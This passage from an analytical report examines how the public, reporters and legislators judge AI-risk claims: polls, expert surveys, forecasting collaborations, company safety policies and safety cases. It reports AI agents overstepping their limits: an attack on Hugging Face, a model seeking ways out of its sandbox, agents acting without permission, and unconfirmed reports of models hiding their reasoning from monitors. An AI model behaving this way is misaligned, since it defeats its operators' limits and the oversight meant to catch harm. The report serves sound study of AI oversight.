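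In an earlier experiment with film reviews, Koehler also tried quoting two typical critics instead of the most and least enthusiastic. Participants rated how much the critics agreed, with higher numbers meaning more agreement. The average was 3.6 for people who saw only the count of good and bad reviews, 2.5 for those who also read the two extreme reviews, and 4.5 for those who read the typical ones. Typical quotations can therefore also mislead readers about expert opinion, because they hide disagreement.

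The usual remedy for false balance is to tell readers where most experts stand. In research announced by Northwestern University (2022), false balance led people to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change. Participants gave less weight to people who deny that consensus when the researchers showed them a statement of it. Koehler's results suggest that such a statement reduces the distortion without removing it.

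### Surveys of AI researchers

Reporters covering the risk of catastrophe from AI have no consensus figure like the one for climate change, where about 97% of climate scientists accept that people are warming the planet. The best-known survey, which AI Impacts ran in late 2023, went to researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

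The wording of the questions made a large difference. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5%. When it asked other respondents for the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, and the answers are evidently rough guesses. The "something like a 10% chance" that Scher quoted on TVW matches the answer to the narrower question.

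The low response rate adds uncertainty. If 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, they were only 6% of everyone invited, and the share among all those invited could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but worried researchers may be more willing than others to answer a survey about AI's dangers. Field's 2025 survey had the same weakness. Both surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face, so neither measures whether it changed researchers' minds.

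Reporters can therefore accurately say that experts disagree about extinction risk, but their choice of experts still matters. A reporter who quotes Yampolskiy at 99% and LeCun at nearly zero is quoting the two ends of the range. Koehler suggests that readers of two opposing comments may settle on a point midway between them, which here would be about 50%, far above either median. Quoting two researchers who both say 5% would make the field look more united than it is. Reporting the range, the survey question and the response rate would be better, though few news stories have room for all three.

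The forecast of extinction is disputed, but some other claims about AI are not. Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR all agree that OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack, so a story that treated this as one side's opinion would create false balance. A story that presented extinction as the settled view of scientists would overstate their agreement.

### Experiments on messages

In 2017 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested whether a warning can protect people from a misleading message. They asked 2,167 Americans to estimate what share of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change, and asked again after showing them different messages.

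| What people saw | Average change in their estimate |
|---|---|
| The 97% figure | up about 20 points |
| A petition said to carry the names of 31,000 scientists who reject the consensus | down about 9 points |
| The figure, then the petition | almost no change |
| The figure, a general warning about misleading tactics, then the petition | up about 6.5 points |
| The figure, a warning with details of the petition's flaws, then the petition | up about 13 points |

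The detailed warning explained, for example, that some of the signatures were fake and that very few signatories were climate scientists. It preserved about two-thirds of the original gain.

John Cook and colleagues published related experiments the same year. In the first, with 714 participants, an article that gave climate scientists and contrarians an equal voice lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus, especially among supporters of free markets. Explaining the tactic beforehand neutralised the effect.

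These warnings protected a correct belief. Similar warnings could also make people reject a sound argument, because they tell people to distrust the next speaker before hearing that person's argument. Sacks and his co-hosts gave their listeners a general warning like this when they suggested that the alarm about AI was a "psyop". A campaigner who says that anyone who doubts the risk is working for the industry does the same. Neither experiment tested messages like these, but listeners who believed the first might have ignored evidence about the July attack, and listeners who believed the second might have ignored Sacks's accurate complaint about Anthropic's prompts.

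Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI causes now, as critics of such warnings often complain. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about catastrophic risk, about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. In every case, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

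This is good evidence that the complaint is wrong about readers, but weaker evidence that it is wrong about legislatures, where a committee that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. The eight House Democrats who said that SB 1047 neglected deepfakes were complaining about lawmaking. Testing headlines in a survey also doesn't measure the effect of months of alarming coverage.

### Polls before and after September

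Many Americans feared AI before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In October 2025, 53% of the 1,770 adults in a Yahoo/YouGov survey thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

The figures were higher after the resignation. In Politico's poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

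The results of 53%, 63% and 73% do not establish a rise, because the questions were different. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" about an event while thinking it unlikely, so the last question should get the highest number even if nobody changed their mind. Only questions that a pollster repeats can show a change.

| Pollster and question | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
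| Bentley-Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | nearly 40% (2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

The earlier Quinnipiac figures come from Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and the Bentley-Gallup figures come from Semafor. In the Quinnipiac polls, opinion of AI worsened between April 2025 and March 2026, months before the attack on Hugging Face, and then held steady. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, but a change that small could be due to chance in a poll of 1,277 people.

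Public attention to the issue rose in September. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The Democratic pollster David Shor, quoted by thezvi, found that the issue's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. It still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

### Whether the campaigns changed minds

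The industry's main argument, that rules would let China overtake the United States, has not persuaded most Americans. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, and 23% said the reverse. Shor found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action even after his questions mentioned the risk from China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

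These polls can't show that the industry's campaign had no effect, because nobody knows what the public would have thought without it. The paid influencers were also a small part of what people saw about AI in 2026. But if the aim was to win majority support for light regulation, the campaign had not succeeded by September.

Safety campaigners can't take much credit for the public's more negative view of AI. Much of the change happened while people were starting to use AI at work and hearing about layoffs, and the polls do not separate these causes. Campaigners also lack majority support for their strongest demand. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico found 48% for a pause and 31% against. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted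 to slow development without stopping it.

A campaign against regulation can succeed without changing these opinions, as long as few people base their votes on them. With the issue ranked 22nd, a legislator could ignore the 86% and lose few votes.

### Jobs and electricity

More people expect AI to take jobs than expect it to threaten humanity. Shor found that 80% thought widespread job losses within five to ten years were at least somewhat likely, while 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected fewer jobs, up from 56% a year earlier, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). On dangers to humanity, 52% in September worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

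Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, has grown without a similar change in opinions about AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that views on AI's effects and its regulation had hardly changed since March 2026, while opposition to a nearby data centre had risen 12 points to 61%.

People give mostly local reasons for opposing data centers. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. The last figure probably understates that distrust, because people tend to mention only one or two things when they answer an open question. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72%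 cited electricity costs, according to Texas Scorecard (2026). That share is so high that respondents probably chose from a list.

In November, voters in ten states approved 40 of 41 local measures restricting data centres or related projects. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes that trackers' counts differ and that the measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes. Opponents had already organised in the places that held votes, so the results overstate how such a vote would go in an average town. But polls found that most supporters of both parties opposed a local data centre, so the direction of the results is not surprising.

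NBC's exit poll suggests that AI also mattered a great deal in the congressional elections, though the question may have covered only data centres. In the poll, 56% of voters called the subject crucial to their vote (23%) or a major factor (33%). The Free Press Journal describes the question as covering "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centres. If it covered both, a voter afraid of extinction and a voter angry about a power bill could have given the same answer.

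About nine in ten voters also called government corruption and the cost of living each a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News (2026). *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reported that more than half of voters told the AP Voter Poll that corruption was crucial to their vote. The figure for AI or data centres was 23%. These results are hard to reconcile with an investment strategist's remark to Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

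Opinions about AI and data centres are still connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who think AI does more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who think it will help society were more open to one. Distrust of AI may explain some people's dislike of data centres, but others may have begun to distrust AI when a data centre arrived. As reported, neither exit poll included a question about whether voters feared that AI could kill large numbers of people, so the 56% doesn't show how many believed the warnings of catastrophe.

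## How to judge a claim made under pressure

A legislator who has to vote this week, or a reporter with an hour to file a story, cannot wait for researchers to settle a claim about AI. They can still judge how far to rely on it, and the same steps work for alarming and reassuring claims.

### Seven steps

1. State the claim precisely, and decide whether it concerns a past event, a measured ability or a forecast, because each needs different evidence. A vague claim is also hard to refute, since its author can always reply that he meant something else. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast, separates premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. Computer logs can settle a disagreement over facts but not one over morals.
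2. Find out what somebody tested, and whether the test matches the claim. Claims often grow between the laboratory and the headline, as when a blackmail rate for one scripted scenario became a rate for all of them.
3. Ask what evidence should exist by now if the claim were true, and whether anyone has looked for it. A thorough search that finds nothing counts heavily against a claim, while a poor search hardly counts at all.
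4. Look for a check by someone who does not depend on the person making the claim. Ten articles that repeat one company's announcement contain one piece of evidence.
5. Note who pays the speaker, and use the answer to decide how much checking the claim needs. It does not show whether the claim is true. This step comes late because people who begin with it often stop there.
6. Set the standard of proof by the decision at hand. An order to stop training a model needs much stronger evidence than a duty to report accidents. Casper and colleagues add that too high a standard can stop people from gathering the very evidence that would meet it.
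7. Write down what would change your mind before the next result arrives. Afterwards it is easy to think of a reason why the result does not count.

### Matching the test to the claim

In their guide for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Salaudeen and colleagues ask exactly what is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. They wrote mainly about companies that overstate what their models can do, but say the method also applies to claims about risk.

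Criteria are things a test can measure directly, such as arithmetic accuracy, while constructs are abstract qualities, such as intelligence. A high score on a maths exam is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent. The same distinction applies to risk claims. "The agent opened a connection that its operator had forbidden" is about a criterion and can be checked against logs. "The agent wants to survive" is about a construct, and anyone who claims it has to explain why the behaviour in the test shows a wish and not, say, confusion over contradictory instructions.

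The guide then lists five kinds of validity to check. The examples here apply them to the disputes over AI risk.

| Validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | A simulated network with no defenders leaves out much of what a real attacker faces. |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with an established measure? | A high score on virology problems did not predict how much a model helped novices in a laboratory. |
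| Construct | Does the test measure what it is meant to measure? | A model may write a threat because the prompt reads like the start of a thriller. |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | An agent in an invented company may behave differently in a real one. |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the result? | A misbehaviour rate of 0% may persuade a firm to give an agent more access. |

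The guide recommends that developers say, before they release a system in a critical field such as healthcare, which claims their tests are meant to support and why. That would help people judge risk claims too, because outsiders could see whether a company had narrowed or widened a claim after getting the results.

### "There is no evidence that AI agents act outside their authority"

This claim is about the record of past events. An agent's authority is whatever the person or company running it has permitted. Because the claim is that no evidence exists, one well-documented case is enough to refute it.

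The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is one such case. OpenAI has described another, involving a model built for long tasks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to hold it. OpenAI then cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model would push ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe, according to an article quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

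OpenAI's interests give no good reason to doubt these accounts. A company might exaggerate its models' power, but a model that ignores its user's limits is hard to sell, and OpenAI gave up a release. Readers who distrust OpenAI can rely on other sources. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI did, and the UK AI Security Institute has reported agents exceeding their instructions in its own tests.

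The claim was weak even before July. If OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack even though it had the records, businesses that keep no such records could miss much smaller breaches indefinitely, so their silence is weak evidence that they haven't had any.

Two narrower claims are easier to defend. The first is that there is no evidence that agents *often* exceed their authority in ordinary office work. Nobody can settle this at present, because the known cases come from tests, training runs and conversations that users chose to post, none of which gives a rate for ordinary use. The second is that there is no evidence that agents act from a lasting agenda of their own. METR's finding that the Hugging Face attackers were mainly trying to understand a scoring system fits this claim, although it rests on an inference about motives. Even if agents have no such agenda, they can still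 do what their owners have forbidden.

How often AI agents overstep their permissions is unknown, and how much this matters depends on the decision. A manager deciding whether to let an agent make payments only needs to know that agents sometimes overstep, because a spending limit is easy to set. A legislator who wants to ban agents from whole industries needs to know how often it happens. Outside auditors could estimate the rate by drawing a random sample of agent sessions from several companies and counting the breaches. Both sides of the dispute should say beforehand what rate would change their minds.

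### "AI could kill us all by the end of the decade"

The belief that Jacob Coxon reported among AI developers is a forecast, and the word "could" makes it hard to assess. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) illustrates the problem with a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and two do not, but you have not seen the other three. If someone asks how confident you are that a star *will* come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one star. If they ask whether a star *could* come up, 4/6 is reasonable, because as many as four sides may have one. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from this kind of ignorance, not from chance. A speaker can therefore honestly give a low answer to the first question and a high one to the second, and listeners who hear "could" may take it to mean "probably will".

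If the claim means only that nobody can rule the disaster out, it is true but weak. If it means that the disaster is likely, the public evidence does not support it. Even Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers a longer period, the next ten years. Informed people disagree about the version that matters for policy, which is that the chance is large enough to act on.

No test can check the forecast directly, but testers can look for the steps that would have to come first. The end of the decade is three or four years away, depending on whether it falls in 2029 or 2030. For everyone to die by then, AI systems would soon have to operate for long periods without human help, defeat attempts to shut them down, and gain some means of killing people everywhere. Agents have already escaped a sandbox. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*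 reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, but also that no AI can yet improve itself without people. So some early steps have appeared, but not the decisive ones. Anyone making a forecast with so little time left should list what they expect to see next year.

Independent checks are scarce, and Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company. Business Standard also repeats an Axios report in which unnamed sources said that some advanced internal models conceal their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. That would be an important step if true, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it. The report is a good reason to send in outside evaluators, but it is poor evidence for any predicted date.

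A legislator may not need to settle the date before acting. If a $1 billion measure really averted a tenth of a $100 trillion loss, roughly one year of the world's output, it would be worth its cost at any risk above 0.01% under the threshold rule for deciding when to act. Human extinction would cost far more than $100 trillion. A worldwide halt would be much harder to justify, because its cost is enormous and governments might fail to enforce it.

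Waiting until 2031 is a poor test of the claim, because survival would prove wrong only those who said the disaster *will* happen. People who make the claim should give a probability now and name an observable result that would lower it.

### Agreeing on tests in advance

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to get people with opposing views of AI risk to agree on such results. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that both would accept. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. FRI recruited eleven "concerned" experts, recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism movement, and eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

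The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change those estimates most.

| | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
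| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups barely converged, and many participants did not credit the project's arguments for the small changes in their views. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance does not seem to explain the gap. This counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the literature better.

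One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI expected the answer to close about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%, of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

The 5% figure is low partly because a consistent sceptic must consider any finding that would greatly raise her estimate unlikely. Suppose she puts the risk at 0.12% and would raise it to 10% after a certain finding. She cannot consistently give that finding more than a 1.2% chance, because 1.2% of 10% is already 0.12%. On average, she expects to learn little from looking. But the figure understates what a written agreement could do if the finding did turn up, since she would have agreed in advance to raise her estimate more than eightyfold.

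The project could not resolve the deeper disagreement. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. A test with results in 2030 can do little to settle a four-century disagreement over when AI will take over from people, and FRI asks how much to trust a group about 2100 if it proves right about 2030.

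One reader of FRI's summary claimed that an argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade people with strong forecasting records. Such a failure is some evidence against an argument, but superforecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress before. In FRI's 2022 tournament, they expected an AI to first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in 2025.

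The groups may also have disagreed less about policy than about probability. One of the sceptics wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Commitments tied to findings

Agreement on a test is more useful if somebody has also agreed what to do about the result. AI companies have made promises of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that set conditions for halting development if safeguards prove insufficient. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, defines levels of AI capability that would meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

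The company that makes such a promise can also rewrite it. When OpenAI published the 2025 version, one critic wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall to see the update, according to Fortune (2025). Others objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its list of dangers. Companies need to revise their policies as they learn more, but they could make the revisions easier to trust by publishing their reasons before they test the next model. People would then have less reason to suspect them of moving a threshold because a model had crossed it.

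Vague promises are hard to check. In August 2026 OpenAI explained a two-week pause in some of its training by saying that its standards "must stay ahead of" the risks. The pause was a real sacrifice, and it shows that a company can slow down in response to what it learns. But outsiders cannot use that statement to predict the next pause or to tell whether the company has failed to pause when it should have.

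On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more definite proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building a model that crossed a threshold, and the first threshold would concern whether they could reliably monitor the model.

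OpenAI suggested measuring progress towards the thresholds with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A model that typically gives the right fragment a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. Scores are comparable only if laboratories use the same text and divide it in the same way. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that comparing laboratories is difficult and that the score misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published scores come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

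A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its perplexity hardly changed. A usable trigger needs a measure that a rival or regulator can reproduce, and someone other than the developer needs to decide when a model has reached the trigger.

### Safety cases

Under a policy based on a trigger, a developer may continue until somebody finds a danger. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must argue that the system is safe enough before continuing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide what risk is acceptable.

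A safety case starts with one claim about one system in one use. For example, a developer might claim that it can train a model for another month without the model harming anyone outside the company. It might support this with smaller claims that the model cannot reach the internet, that a monitor will catch it if it tries, and that staff will stop the training in time. The developer gives evidence for each claim and states its assumptions. Reviewers can then object that the evidence for a smaller claim is weak, or that the main claim could be false even if all the smaller ones are true, for example because an employee could carry the model's code out of the building.

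In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity appears at each new level of ability.

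*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the details. The documents must cover the model's training, containment and monitoring. A colleague in a different role from the authors looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alarm, training pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the company publishes what it learns from serious incidents.

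The strongest objection is that OpenAI reviews its own work. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review between stages of development, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, because one level of management holds all the current ones. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, has resigned. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports his argument that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that rules will not fix this without a change of culture. The dissenting report improves on a document that nobody has to challenge, but its author still works for the company, so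 an outside reviewer with the power to refuse approval would be a stronger check.

Proving safety is difficult even for an honest developer. To be 95% confident that a model seriously misbehaves in fewer than one run in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If customers use the model a million times a day, a rate just under that limit would still produce nearly a hundred failures. This confidence holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model does not behave better when it recognises a test.

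OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. Three independent layers that each failed once in a hundred attempts would all fail together once in a million, but if one skill let a model defeat all three, they would fail together once in a hundred. A safety case therefore has to show that the layers do not share a weakness, which is harder with capable models. thezvi also worries about arguments that work through a list of known risks, because the list will leave out any risk nobody has thought of. He doubts that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system.

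These objections matter much less when the use is narrow. After the July attack, OpenAI concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. A developer that cannot show a model is safe online may still be able to show it is safe offline, and a reviewer can approve only offline use.
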